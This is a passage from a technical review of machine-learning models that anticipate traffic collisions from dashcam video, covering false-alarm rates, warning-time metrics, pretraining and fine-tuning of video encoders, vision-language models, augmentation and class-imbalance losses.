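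| False-positive rate per window | False alarms per hour | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 18 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1.8 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.18 | 5% |
| 0.001% | 0.018 | 33% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 200,000 windows. By the rule of three, a developer would need more than 330 hours of driving without a false alarm to confirm that rate.

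The Matthews correlation coefficient, which Orlova and colleagues report alongside AUC, shows this drop, whereas recall, false-positive rate and AUC do not. It combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives into a number from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. For this model, it is 0.85 on the balanced test and 0.01 on the road.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the false-positive rate used. In *Beyond the Beep*, the false-positive rates on the Nexar test range from 4.6% to 12.2%, which would mean 83 to 220 false alarms an hour. The true figure is probably lower, because Nexar's negatives are recordings triggered by a jolt, and most driving is calmer.

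### Thresholds, smoothing and repeated alarms

Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. The model in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* had an average recall of 47% one second before the crash when its false-positive rate was limited to 10%, and 11% when the limit was 1%. At one decision every two seconds, even a 1% limit would allow 18 false alarms an hour.

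*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which predicts when cars will change lanes, sets its alarm threshold so that at most 5% of recordings without a lane change contain a false alarm. This is much stricter than allowing false alarms in 5% of windows. A 40-second clip has 20 two-second windows, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of such clips would contain at least one.

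A threshold chosen on a small validation set is uncertain. If 5 of 100 negative clips exceed it, the 95% interval for the true false-positive rate is 2% to 11%, so a rate of 9% on the test set wouldn't mean that anything had gone wrong. Choosing the threshold on the test set instead would bring the rate back to 5% but hide this uncertainty.

*Smoothing* combines several successive scores before deciding. A simple version raises an alarm only when two windows in a row score above the threshold. If errors were independent, this would reduce the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.25%, or from 90 false alarms an hour to about 4.5. But errors persist, because a parked van that looks threatening in one window usually still does in the next. If 60% of false alarms continue into the following window, 3% of windows still trigger a false alarm. Waiting for a second two-second window also delays the alarm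 by two seconds, which is longer than the median of 1.7 seconds that human annotators left before impact. Overlapping windows shorten the delay, but their errors are even more alike.

The lane-change system uses a recursive Bayesian filter, which updates its previous estimate with each new observation. The effect of such a filter can be checked with the *flip rate*, the share of consecutive pairs of predictions that differ. Ten predictions that alternate between "danger" and "safe" have a flip rate of 100%, while ten that change once have a rate of 11%. A low flip rate shows that the output is steady but not that it is accurate, since a model that never raises an alarm has a flip rate of zero.

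*Repeated-alarm rules* treat a run of alarms as one. If the 90 false alarms an hour come in runs of five, the driver gets 18 warnings an hour. Some systems could also stay silent for a fixed time after each warning, but this might suppress a real warning that follows a false one.

Xiong and colleagues count a run of alarms as one false alarm if no real danger occurs during it or in the next three seconds. At one false alarm every two minutes, their better monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, and at one every 30 seconds it detected 71% to 84%. They chose the alarm thresholds on the test data, so the comparison between monitors is fair, but a threshold fixed in advance might give different rates.

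### When a long warning time is a bad sign

Papers on accident anticipation usually report the mean time-to-accident, the average interval between a model's first alarm and the crash. Many, including *A Dynamic Spatial-temporal Attention Network for Early Anticipation of Traffic Accidents* (2021), which introduced DSTA, also average it over different alarm thresholds. Fang and colleagues describe varying the threshold from 0 to 1. At thresholds near 0, almost any model raises an alarm on the first frame, so its time-to-accident is the full interval from the start of the clip to the crash.

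A model can score well on average warning time without recognising anything. Suppose a ten-second clip ends in a crash. A model that chooses at random, with even odds, whether to raise an alarm after every two seconds would average 6.1 seconds of warning. A model that raises an alarm immediately on every clip would average nearly ten.

UString and DSTA did little better than chance on the Nexar test, but their mean warning times were 9.1 and 9.8 seconds. Moura and colleagues describe the test clips as about ten seconds long, so the alarms typically came near the start of the clip. (Goldshmidt and colleagues plot some warnings of 14 seconds, so they may have used longer clips.) The two Nexar models ranked the clips far better but had shorter warning times, of 4.9 and 3.9 seconds. Bao and colleagues, who developed UString, had cautioned that a model with many false positives can have a very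 long warning time.

Zhao and colleagues count only alarms raised after the danger has become visible, and give a missed crash a warning time of zero. The highest possible average warning time is therefore 1.86 seconds on CAP (the larger part of MM-AU) and 1.66 seconds on DADA-2000. They also compare models only at thresholds that keep the false-positive rate below a limit, by default 10% of half-second segments. This limit is still lenient, because it allows 12 false-positive segments a minute, while they call more than one false alarm a minute unacceptable. Merging successive segments into one alarm would reduce the number of false alarms.

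The limit affects the measured warning time even with this stricter definition. On CAP, the same model from *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* had an average warning time of 0.82 seconds with a 1% limit, 1.13 seconds with a 10% limit and 1.82 seconds with no limit.

Averages that leave out missed crashes have a different problem. *Beyond the Beep* reports the mean warning time among detected events for three models of different sizes:

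| Model | Events detected in advance | Mean warning, detected events | Mean warning, misses as zero | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 91.3% | 1.31 s | 1.20 s | 4.6% |
| Medium | 89.9% | 1.42 s | 1.28 s | 9.7% |
| Small | 85.5% | 1.46 s | 1.25 s | 12.2% |

Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the smaller models' longer average warnings to the fact that these models miss events that develop late, so the events they do detect leave more time for a warning. This can't be the whole explanation. Counting each miss as zero, as in the fourth column, removes the advantage of missing late-developing events, and the large model still has the shortest average. The smaller models must therefore have raised the alarm earlier on some of the same events. Their higher false-positive rates suggest they did so partly because they raise alarms more readily.

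## Starting from a pretrained model

In *transfer learning*, a developer first trains a network on plentiful video without crash labels, then on a few hundred labelled clips. The network then only has to learn from the labelled clips which of the patterns it has already learned are signs of danger.

The process has two or three stages:

1. *General pretraining.* A large laboratory trains the network on hundreds of thousands of clips or more, mostly of people doing everyday things, and publishes the weights.
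2. *Driving pretraining* (optional). The developer continues the same training on unlabelled driving video. Researchers call this domain-adaptive pretraining.
3. *Fine-tuning.* The developer removes the layers that served only the pretraining task, adds a new output layer for "event" and "no event", and trains on the labelled clips.

The *encoder*, the layers that turn video into features, carries over from the pretrained model. In Zhou's model, VideoMAEv2-Base, the encoder has 86 million weights, while a new output layer for two classes has 768 × 2 + 2 = 1,538. Almost every weight therefore has a useful value before training on the labelled clips begins.

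### Learning from hidden pieces of video

Pretraining without labels requires a task whose correct answers come from the data itself. In *masked video modelling*, the training program hides most of a clip and the network predicts the hidden parts.

VideoMAE learns by predicting hidden pixels in video clips. It cuts a clip of 16 frames into 1,568 pieces, each with 2 × 16 × 16 × 3 = 1,536 pixel values. If the program hides 90% of the pieces, the encoder receives the remaining 157, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the 1,411 hidden pieces. The training loss is the average squared difference between their predicted and true pixel values. One clip supplies about 2.2 million values to predict, whereas a crash label supplies a single yes or no. These values need no annotation, but they are highly correlated, so they provide far less information than 2.2 million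 separate labels would.

Zhou notes that VideoMAE still learns well with 90–95% of a clip hidden, because neighbouring frames are so similar. That similarity would also let the network copy a missing piece from the previous frame if the hidden positions changed between frames, so VideoMAE hides the same positions throughout the clip. To fill in a hidden bumper, the network has to use the visible parts of the car to infer how it is moving.

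V-JEPA 2, an encoder from Meta, is trained to predict the features of hidden regions of a video instead of their pixels. The target features come from a second copy of the encoder, which processes the whole clip and whose weights follow the first copy's with a delay. The exact pixels of a tree in the wind are unpredictable, but a network that predicts features can leave them out and still represent the tree and its movement relative to the camera.

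Older methods pretrain on class labels or captions, which people have to supply. These methods may be less suitable for crashes because a single frame is often enough to predict the label or caption. For example, a tennis court is usually enough to identify a clip of tennis. A car ahead that stays at a steady distance could easily have the same caption as one that is rapidly getting closer, but only the second is dangerous.

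### Comparing kinds of pretraining

Orlova and colleagues tested this idea by fine-tuning several pretrained video transformers on DoTA and, separately, on DADA-2000. The transformers had nearly the same design, with a single linear layer on top, so most of the difference in their results should come from pretraining. Each trained for 50 epochs of 50,000 randomly drawn windows. Both datasets have thousands of crash videos, so the results may not hold for datasets with only a few hundred.

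The table shows seven of the medium-sized ("Base") models. Kinetics accuracy is the share of human actions a model identifies correctly in a standard benchmark. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, here at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | What it learned from | Kinetics accuracy | MCC, DoTA | MCC, DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViViT | Class labels | 79.9% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VideoMAE | Hidden pixels | 81.0% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
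| MVD | Hidden features from other masked models | 83.4% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| SMILE | Hidden features from a vision-language model | 83.4% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Hidden pixels, then class labels | 86.6% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| UMT | Features from a vision-language model | 87.4% | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| InternVideo2 | Video features, captions and audio | 88.4% | 0.52 | 0.44 |

Kinetics accuracy is a poor guide to crash detection, so a developer who picks an encoder from a general video leaderboard could easily pick a bad one. Across all nine Base models in the study, the rank correlation between Kinetics accuracy and MCC on DoTA is −0.08. InternVideo2 has the highest Kinetics accuracy but is one of the three weakest models on both crash datasets.

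The evidence against pretraining with captions is less clear than it looks in the table. UMT and InternVideo2 read eight frames at five per second, while the other models read 16 at ten per second, which may explain some of the deficit of UMT and InternVideo2. SMILE also learned from a vision-language model, but it reads 16 frames and was trained to predict hidden regions, and its MCC on DoTA is only two points below VideoMAE's. Masking and frame rate may therefore matter as much as the use of language.

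The evidence against pretraining on class labels comes mainly from ViViT. R(2+1)D, an older convolutional network that also represents class-label pretraining in the study, had an AUC of 0.815 on DoTA, compared with 0.863 for VideoMAE-Base. It is clearly worse, but by less than one would expect from ViViT's MCC.

The choice of masked method makes little difference. Orlova and colleagues compared VideoMAE with three variants, one that predicts motion paths, one that predicts groups of features and one that hides mostly the moving parts of a clip. All four had AUCs between 0.863 and 0.866, so close that another random seed might change their ranking.

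### Continuing on ordinary driving video

General pretraining video contains little footage from a moving car. Orlova and colleagues therefore continued pretraining a small VideoMAE model with 22 million weights before fine-tuning it. They used three collections: more general video, ordinary driving from BDD100K, and a mixture in which 40% of each batch came from CAP, a collection of accident videos that also contain some normal driving. This table gives MCC averaged over all thresholds.

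| Extra pretraining | DoTA | DADA-2000 | Trained on DADA-2000, tested on DoTA | Trained on DoTA, tested on DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.481 | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| General video | 0.516 | 0.485 | 0.438 | 0.462 |
| Ordinary driving | 0.549 | 0.521 | 0.470 | 0.497 |
| Ordinary driving and accidents | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.471 | 0.498 |

Training on video of ordinary driving raised the score by three to four points in every test, including those on the dataset the model had not trained on. Training on more video of general subjects made almost no difference, so the gain came from the kind of video and not from longer training.

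Adding accidents to the pretraining data produced no further gain. CAP may share videos with DoTA, since the larger collection that CAP belongs to does. Any overlap would have favoured the version pretrained with accidents, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing. A plausible explanation is that the network learns from pretraining how traffic normally moves, and from the labelled clips what a crash looks like.

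This helps a developer with few crashes, because ordinary driving is easy to record. BDD100K contains roughly 1,100 hours of video. At the average speed in the 100-Car study, the 200-car fleet in the earlier estimate would drive about 50,000 hours a year, so it could record as much in eight days. But its cameras would have to record continuously, since a braking trigger saves very little ordinary driving. The developer should also leave the test vehicles' recordings out of the pretraining video, or the final test will include streets and cameras that the encoder was already trained on.

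The extra training used 12 million samples, about 3% of the number in the original pretraining. Larger models gained less from it. The Base model's AUC on DoTA rose from 0.863 to 0.879, and the Large model's rose by even less. Orlova and colleagues have published the adapted encoders, so a developer can try them without repeating the extra training.

A later comparison used far more driving video. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) used the V-JEPA method to pretrain a billion-weight encoder entirely on about 110,000 hours of dashcam video. They compared it with four encoders pretrained on other video. They froze the weights of all five encoders and trained only small output networks to predict collision risk and the car's speed.

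| Encoder | Weights | AP, collision risk | Average speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA on driving video | 1.0 billion | 0.893 | 1.27 m/s |
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.0 billion | 0.877 | 1.89 m/s |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1.0 billion | 0.853 | 2.08 m/s |
| V-JEPA 2.1, larger | 1.9 billion | 0.848 | 1.58 m/s |
| Cosmos-Embed1 (video and text) | 1.0 billion | 0.490 | 2.72 m/s |

Training on driving video reduced the speed error by a third compared with V-JEPA 2, but improved the AP for collision risk by only 0.016. The AP also measures agreement with the researchers' previous collision model, BADAS-2.0, rather than with what happened on the road, so an encoder that reproduces that model's mistakes would score well. The weak result for Cosmos-Embed1 is consistent with the suspicion that learning to match video to text is poor preparation for judging danger.

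### Training on one crash dataset and testing on another

If pretraining supplies general knowledge of traffic, a fine-tuned model should do almost as well on test clips from a different dataset as on clips from its own. Orlova and colleagues tested each model on both. The VideoMAE models here had the extra driving pretraining, and the figures are AUCs.

| Model | Weights | DoTA to DoTA | DADA to DoTA | DADA to DADA | DoTA to DADA |
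|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VidNeXt | 125 million | 0.739 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.724 |
| MOVAD | 153 million | 0.822 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.752 |
| R(2+1)D | 27 million | 0.815 | 0.764 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| VideoMAE-Small | 22 million | 0.864 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.843 |
| VideoMAE-Base | 86 million | 0.879 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.858 |
| VideoMAE-Large | 304 million | 0.884 | 0.850 | 0.885 | 0.866 |

("DADA to DoTA" means trained on DADA-2000 and tested on DoTA.)

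On the DADA-2000 test, the VideoMAE models scored less than two points lower when trained on DoTA instead of DADA-2000. VideoMAE-Small scored 0.843 without any DADA-2000 labels, while MOVAD, a system designed for traffic accidents, scored 0.770 after training on DADA-2000. On the DoTA test, the VideoMAE models scored 3.4 to 4.7 points lower when trained on DADA-2000 instead of DoTA. DADA-2000 has fewer than half as many videos as DoTA, which may explain why it is the less useful training set.

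The older systems' performance drops by a similar amount when switching datasets, so pretraining raised performance more than it reduced that drop. VideoMAE-Small also has only a modest lead over the best specialised system, ISCRTAD, which adds estimates of depth and each road user's path. ISCRTAD had published AUCs of 0.862 on DoTA and 0.827 when tested on DADA-2000. VideoMAE-Small beats these by 0.002 and 0.016, although it has about a sixteenth as many weights.

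Both datasets consist entirely of crash videos, and the negatives are the normal frames in the same videos. The cross-tests therefore show that the models recognise crashes in another collection of crash footage, but don't measure how often the models would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic.

### Random weights, pretraining and distillation

The largest reported gain from pretraining comes from Nexar. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues wanted a transformer with 22 million weights that could run inside a vehicle. Meta had not released a V-JEPA 2 encoder that small, so they pretrained their own on 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos by training it to predict hidden features. They tested three versions on 888 clips of less common events, such as collisions with animals or in fog.

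| Training | AP | F1 | False-positive rate | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, then labels | 0.693 | 0.629 | 35.5% | 63% |
| Pretraining, then labels | 0.974 | 0.880 | 20.6% | 95% |
| Pretraining, then labels and distillation | 0.984 | 0.926 | 9.1% | 94% |

The recall column was calculated from the published F1 scores and false-positive rates, assuming 435 positives, the number that fits the reported detection rates for each type of event. With that many positives, a random ranking would have an AP of about 0.49. Goldshmidt and colleagues call the result from random weights "near-random", but its AP of 0.693 is well above 0.49, so the network had learned something, though far too little for use in a car.

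These results come from a large dataset. The company's training set had grown to 178,500 labelled videos, which supply about 2 million windows. The researchers don't state how many labels each version used, but the distillation ran for 4,000 steps of 512 windows, or about 2 million in total. If the version with random weights had the same labels, a transformer trained from scratch on a few hundred clips would presumably do even worse. The 28-point gain from pretraining could be larger or smaller with so few labels, because the pretrained version would also have less to learn from.

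The comparison also doesn't show that the pretraining video had to come from Nexar's own cameras. Testing this would require a fourth version that starts from a general encoder of the same size, such as VideoMAE-Small.

*Distillation* trains a small "student" network to reproduce the scores of a larger "teacher". A label records only that a clip is a near-miss, while a teacher's score of 0.6 also indicates that the clip is borderline. Goldshmidt and colleagues divide the teacher's outputs by a temperature of 4 before converting them to probabilities, which moves the scores closer to 0.5 and preserves more of these distinctions. For example, outputs of 2.0 and 0.5 normally give a probability of 0.82 for the first class. Dividing them by 4 gives 0.5 and 0.125, which lowers that probability to 0.59.

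For the first 3,000 steps, the penalty gave 60% of its weight to the teacher's probabilities, 30% to the true labels, and 10% to how closely the two networks' internal features matched. The last 1,000 steps used only the true labels. By the calculation above, distillation more than halved the false alarms and barely changed recall.

A developer with a few hundred clips can't train such a teacher but can use a published one. Nexar has released the weights of the collision model it trained on its 1,500 public videos. If the task is similar, fine-tuning that model or using it as a teacher is probably a better start than using a general encoder. However, its training data contain no collisions or near-misses with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, so the model has the same gaps.

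### Freezing the encoder or fine-tuning it

The developer can freeze the encoder and train only the new output layers, or train all the weights. Freezing leaves far fewer trainable weights, which makes it harder for the model to memorise the labelled clips. It also reduces the compute needed for training. In *VAGNet*, the frozen encoder does 101.85 billion operations per frame and the trained part only 0.033 billion. A developer who saves the encoder's output once can therefore try dozens of output networks quickly, but must run the encoder again after altering the training clips.

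The drawback is that a frozen encoder can't learn to represent anything new. Goldshmidt and colleagues measured the cost in their 2025 paper, using V-JEPA 2 with 300 million weights:

| Output layers | AP, frozen encoder | AP, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 0.707 | 0.928 |
| Attentive probe and linear layer | 0.782 | 0.929 |
| Attentive probe and three layers | 0.771 | 0.939 |

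V-JEPA 2 turns a clip into 2,048 tokens. Averaging them can obscure a small hazard, since an object that fills 20 tokens contributes only 1% of the average. The *attentive probe* instead learns 12 sets of weights that emphasise different tokens, using about 78,000 trainable parameters. It raised AP by 7.5 points with the frozen encoder but by only 0.1 with the fine-tuned one, probably because fine-tuning had already changed the features so that averaging was enough.

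Fine-tuning added between 15 and 22 points. The paper doesn't state whether these runs trained on Nexar's 1,500 public videos or its 40,000 private ones. Adjusting 300 million weights carries much less risk of overfitting with 40,000 videos than with 1,500. The AP of 0.939 is higher than either model's AP on the Nexar test in the same paper (0.86 and 0.91), so it was probably measured on different clips.

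Results from a frozen encoder can still be good if the output network is better suited to the task. *VAGNet* feeds the features from successive frames into a small transformer and a graph network, which relate each moment to earlier ones. On the Nexar test, this raised AP from 76.3% with plain output layers to 81.3%. The researchers also kept the trained part the same and swapped the frozen encoder:

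| Frozen encoder | AP, DAD | AP, Nexar |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (single images) | 54.8% | 62.9% |
| I3D (video) | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| SlowFast (video) | 62.9% | 73.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 (video) | 78.0% | 81.3% |

This is some of the most useful evidence for a small project, because the Nexar training set has only 1,500 videos and every row used the same labels. Replacing the oldest encoder with the newest added 18 points.

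Zhou used the same VideoMAEv2-Base encoder but fine-tuned it, and obtained a mean AP of 0.748. It would be wrong to conclude that freezing works better, because the two studies trained and tested on different videos:

| | *VAGNet* | Zhou | Nexar's open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | VideoMAEv2-Base | VideoMAEv2-Base | V-JEPA 2 Large |
| Encoder's weights | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned |
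| Labelled videos for training | 1,500 | 316 | 1,500 |
| Test | Official test set | Other public training videos, probably 485 | Official test set |
| AP | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Zhou had about a fifth as many training videos and took the test clips from Nexar's public training set, so the lower score may have nothing to do with fine-tuning. *VAGNet* and the open model are easier to compare because they use the same training and test sets. The fine-tuned model scores five points higher, but it also has a different and larger encoder. Fine-tuning looks worthwhile with 1,500 videos, but it is unclear whether it helps with 300.

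An intermediate option is *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes each large table of weights and adds a small trainable correction. A 768 by 768 table has 589,824 weights. A rank-4 correction to it is the product of two thin tables, 768 by 4 and 4 by 768, which together have 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. In *BADAS-3.0*, Goldshmidt and colleagues adapted their driving planner this way, training 7.8 million weights out of about a billion. The planner's score on a planning benchmark rose from 89.0 to 90.0 out of 100. They don't report a similar test for collision warnings.

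With a few hundred clips, it makes sense to start by training an attentive probe on a frozen encoder, then try LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same folds and seeds. If full fine-tuning doesn't beat the frozen version by more than the variation between seeds, the frozen version is the safer choice.

### Learning rate, stopping and model size

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. A rate suited to random weights can, within a few hundred steps, erase what the encoder learned in pretraining. Goldshmidt and colleagues fine-tuned at a rate of 0.00001, as did Zhou. *VAGNet* used 0.0001 for its output network, which starts from random weights and so has no pretraining to preserve.

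Orlova and colleagues used a higher learning rate of 0.0005 for their Base and Large models but reduced it layer by layer towards the input. With a layer decay of 0.6, each group of layers trains at 60% of the rate of the group above it. In a network with 12 groups, the lowest group trains at 0.6^12, or about 0.2%, of the rate of the output layer. The early layers therefore change little, which preserves their response to edges and simple movements that are much the same in any video. These settings came from a recipe for HMDB51, a small dataset of human actions, so they are a reasonable starting point for other small datasets.

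Stopping early matters more as the labelled set shrinks. Zhou trained for only three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best mean AP on 110 validation videos. With so few videos, differences between epochs are partly due to chance. If cross-validation shows that results usually peak around the third epoch, always training for three epochs is more reliable than picking the best epoch in each run. Orlova and colleagues chose the checkpoint separately for AUC and for MCC, so the two figures they report for a model may come from different checkpoints, only one of which a developer can deploy.

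A larger pretrained model isn't necessarily worse on a small dataset, even though its extra weights let it memorise more. In Orlova and colleagues' study, MCC on DoTA rose from 0.56 for VideoMAE-Small to 0.59 for Base and 0.62 for Large. However, they had thousands of labelled videos. Much of the benefit of size can also disappear after driving pretraining and distillation. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues report a mean AP on the Nexar test of 0.933 for their smallest model and 0.940 for one with 14 times as many weights. The small model takes 2.8 milliseconds per window on a data-centre processor, and the large one takes 34.

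A developer can also speed up a trained model by merging similar tokens. Zhou found that in the later layers, tokens from neighbouring moments were nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, whereas tokens from different parts of the picture were not. Merging tokens from neighbouring moments halved the computation and lowered mean AP from 0.748 to 0.744.

### Asking a vision-language model

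A vision-language model takes images or video with a written question and produces a written answer. It could in principle recognise a near-miss without any labelled clips, because it was trained on a very wide range of images and text.

An alarm needs a numerical score, so a model that answers in text has to be made to produce one. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues asked Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 a yes-or-no question about a collision, with "A" and "B" as the possible answers, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't provide these probabilities, so they had it write a number between 0 and 1 and averaged three attempts.

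*BADAS-3.0* reports AP for these models, Nexar's video models and Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba. The Nexar column shows the mean AP over three warning times.

| Model | Labelled data for fine-tuning | Nexar | DAD | DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | None | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.863 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B | None | 0.694 | 0.141 | 0.939 |
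| Qwen3-VL 2B | None | 0.705 | 0.141 | 0.886 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 17,479 videos with descriptions | 0.706 | 0.659 | 0.953 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 2B, fine-tuned | 479,214 clips | 0.889 | 0.602 | 0.978 |
| Nexar's open video model | 1,500 videos | Not given | 0.893 | 0.991 |
| Nexar's smallest video model | Up to 178,500 videos | 0.933 | 0.870 | 0.992 |

Without fine-tuning, all three vision-language models did better than chance, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was only slightly better on the Nexar test. The open video model, with 1,500 labelled videos, beat every vision-language model on DAD and DADA-2000, including those fine-tuned on far more data. Its advantage on DAD is large, but the estimate is imprecise because that test has only 13 positives.

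The figures for Cosmos-Reason2 are not reliable to three decimal places. Goldshmidt and colleagues first reported 0.743 before fine-tuning and 0.859 after it on the Nexar challenge, then gave 0.694 and 0.889 in a later paper. They say the later paper uses the earlier predictions, so the difference probably comes from the scoring or from which part of the test set they counted. Developers of a competing model also made all the comparisons, and they chose the questions and the fine-tuning settings. The three vision-language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better without labels.

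A pretrained model's scores can be hard to turn into alarms. Before fine-tuning, Cosmos-Reason2's scores for collisions peaked at only about 0.53, while those for ordinary driving stayed below 0.003. A threshold of 0.5 would miss many collisions, even where the model scored them higher than ordinary driving. A few hundred labelled clips are enough to help a developer choose a lower threshold without training the model.

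Vision-language models may be more useful for describing events than for detecting them. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-VL with 4.4 billion weights to name the hazard in a frame and recommend an action, such as braking. They used 6,862 examples and a form of LoRA that trained 11.8 million weights. The recommended action matched the annotators' wording exactly in 43.6% of test cases, up from 12.2% before fine-tuning. Exact matching is a strict test, because "brake now" and "slow down immediately" would count as different answers. The video model still detects when there is danger, and the language model only describes the frame that the video model selects.

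## Augmentation, rebalancing and synthetic crashes

A pretrained model still has to learn to recognise danger from a small number of labelled clips. The easiest way to get more varied training data from them is *augmentation*, which means randomly altering each clip every time the model trains on it. The clip keeps its label, so the alteration must not change whether the clip shows danger or how soon the danger arrives.

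### Altering existing clips

| Alteration | What the model learns to cope with | When the label becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Crop and zoom | Other camera positions and lenses | The crop cuts out the hazard |
| Brightness and colour | Other times of day and camera settings | A pedestrian at night fades into black |
| Blur | Dirty lenses, vibration, cheap cameras | The blur erases a small or distant hazard |
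| Painted rain and snow | Bad weather | The overlay hides the hazard |
| Mirroring | Hazards from either side | The label names a side, such as "left turn" |
| Time shift | Events at any point in the clip | The window moves out of the dangerous period |
| Change of speed | Faster and slower traffic | The time to collision changes |
| Mixing two clips | Borderline cases | The mixture hides the hazard or invents one |

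Goldshmidt and colleagues (2025) used ten alterations, all of which affect only the picture. Five change brightness, contrast or colour, two add blur, and three paint on rain, snow or shadow. Each has a 20% to 50% chance of being applied to a clip, so a clip receives about three on average, and about 2% of clips receive none. The program should choose the settings once per clip, because new settings for every frame would make the picture flicker. Painted rain leaves the traffic moving as it did on a dry road, so the model doesn't learn that cars take longer to stop in the wet.

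*Zooming* in on a clip doesn't change the time to collision estimated from how fast a car grows in the image. If a car ahead is 100 pixels wide and growing by 50 pixels a second, it will arrive in roughly 100/50 = 2 seconds at a constant closing speed. Enlarging every frame by 20% makes it 120 pixels wide and growing by 60, which still gives 2 seconds. The zoom must stay constant throughout the clip, or a parked car will seem to approach. Zooming also affects estimates in metres. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tested *BADAS-3.0* on cameras outside its training range, its speed estimates were off by a roughly constant factor.

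*Changing the speed* is riskier. Playing a clip at 1.5 times its normal speed shortens a 1.7-second warning to 1.1 seconds, so the developer has to recalculate the labels. It also multiplies every deceleration by 1.5², or 2.25. A normal stop at 0.3 g then looks like one at 0.68 g, above the 0.65 g threshold that SHRP 2 used to search for hard braking. The clip is still labelled as ordinary driving but now appears to show an emergency stop. Speeding the clip up by only 10% raises the same stop to 0.36 g.

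*Time shifts* matter most when the event always happens at the same point in the clip. DAD's crashes fall in the last half-second, and CCD's fall in the last two seconds, according to *NSF-HRPT* (2026), which presents another anticipation model. A model that processes each clip from the beginning could learn to raise its score as the clip goes on. Cutting shorter pieces that start at random times removes that clue, as long as each piece is labelled by how long before impact it ends. With a 1.5-second label window, a piece that ends 1.4 seconds before impact is positive, but one that ends 1.6 seconds before is negative.

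*Mirroring* moves traffic to the other side of the road. A mirrored crash is still a crash, but mirrored clips of ordinary driving can teach the model that a dangerous situation is safe. In the United States, oncoming cars normally pass on the left. A mirrored clip shows them passing harmlessly on the right, where a real oncoming car could be driving the wrong way. Mirroring therefore suits a model for both Japan and the United States better than one for a single country. The developer should mirror both classes equally, because otherwise the model could learn to predict the label from reversed lettering on signs.

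*Mixing* takes two forms. One blends two clips, for example 70% near-miss and 30% ordinary driving, and sets the label to 0.7. This discourages overconfident scores, but the lower label doesn't mean the near-miss was less dangerous. The other pastes a patch of one clip over another and sets the label by area. If a patch of ordinary driving covers 30% of a near-miss clip, the label is again 0.7, although the cyclist in danger may fill only 2% of the frame and be either fully visible or completely hidden.

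### Oversampling, class weights and focal loss

Near-misses are usually a small minority of the training windows. *Oversampling* repeats them, and *class weights* increase their penalty. *Focal loss* shrinks the penalty on windows that the model already classifies well. It multiplies the cross-entropy penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer and γ is often 2.

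Suppose a batch of 100 windows contains two near-misses that the model scores at 0.30, eight hard stops at traffic lights that it wrongly scores at 0.60, and 90 windows of quiet driving that it scores at 0.05. The table gives each group's total penalty and its share of the whole.

| | 2 near-misses | 8 hard stops | 90 quiet windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.41 (17%) | 7.33 (51%) | 4.62 (32%) |
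| Near-misses weighted by 10 | 24.1 (67%) | 7.33 (20%) | 4.62 (13%) |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.18 (31%) | 2.64 (69%) | 0.01 (0.3%) |

Class weights increase the contribution of near-misses to the loss, while focal loss gives more weight to clips the model classifies poorly, which here are mostly the hard stops. Repeating each near-miss ten times has the same effect on the totals as a weight of 10, but augmentation makes each repeat look slightly different, so the clip is harder to memorise.

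Both methods have side effects. Giving positives a weight of 10 multiplies the odds the model predicts by about 10. An event with a true probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 10 to 9, so its score is about 0.53. A threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm at a real risk of only 10%, so the developer has to choose the threshold again using validation data with a realistic mix of clips.

Focal loss is more vulnerable to wrong labels than cross-entropy. If a mislabelled "near-miss" scores 0.05 and a genuine one scores 0.90, the mislabelled clip's penalty is 28 times the genuine clip's under cross-entropy, but about 2,600 times under focal loss. Focal loss is therefore a poor choice until someone has checked the labels.

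In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt and colleagues trained their second model on a dataset that was about 88% negative, but sampled two negatives for every positive. Each positive was therefore drawn about 3.7 times as often as each negative. Sampling equal numbers would have repeated the same positives even more often.

Other losses vary the weight within a clip. Bao and colleagues' loss gives less weight to frames long before the crash. *EQ-TAA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar exponential weight and multiplies the penalty on negatives by 0.7. In a five-second clip whose accident starts at four seconds, the average weight of a positive frame is about 0.40, so with equal numbers of positive and negative clips, the negatives still have about 1.7 times as much weight as the positives.

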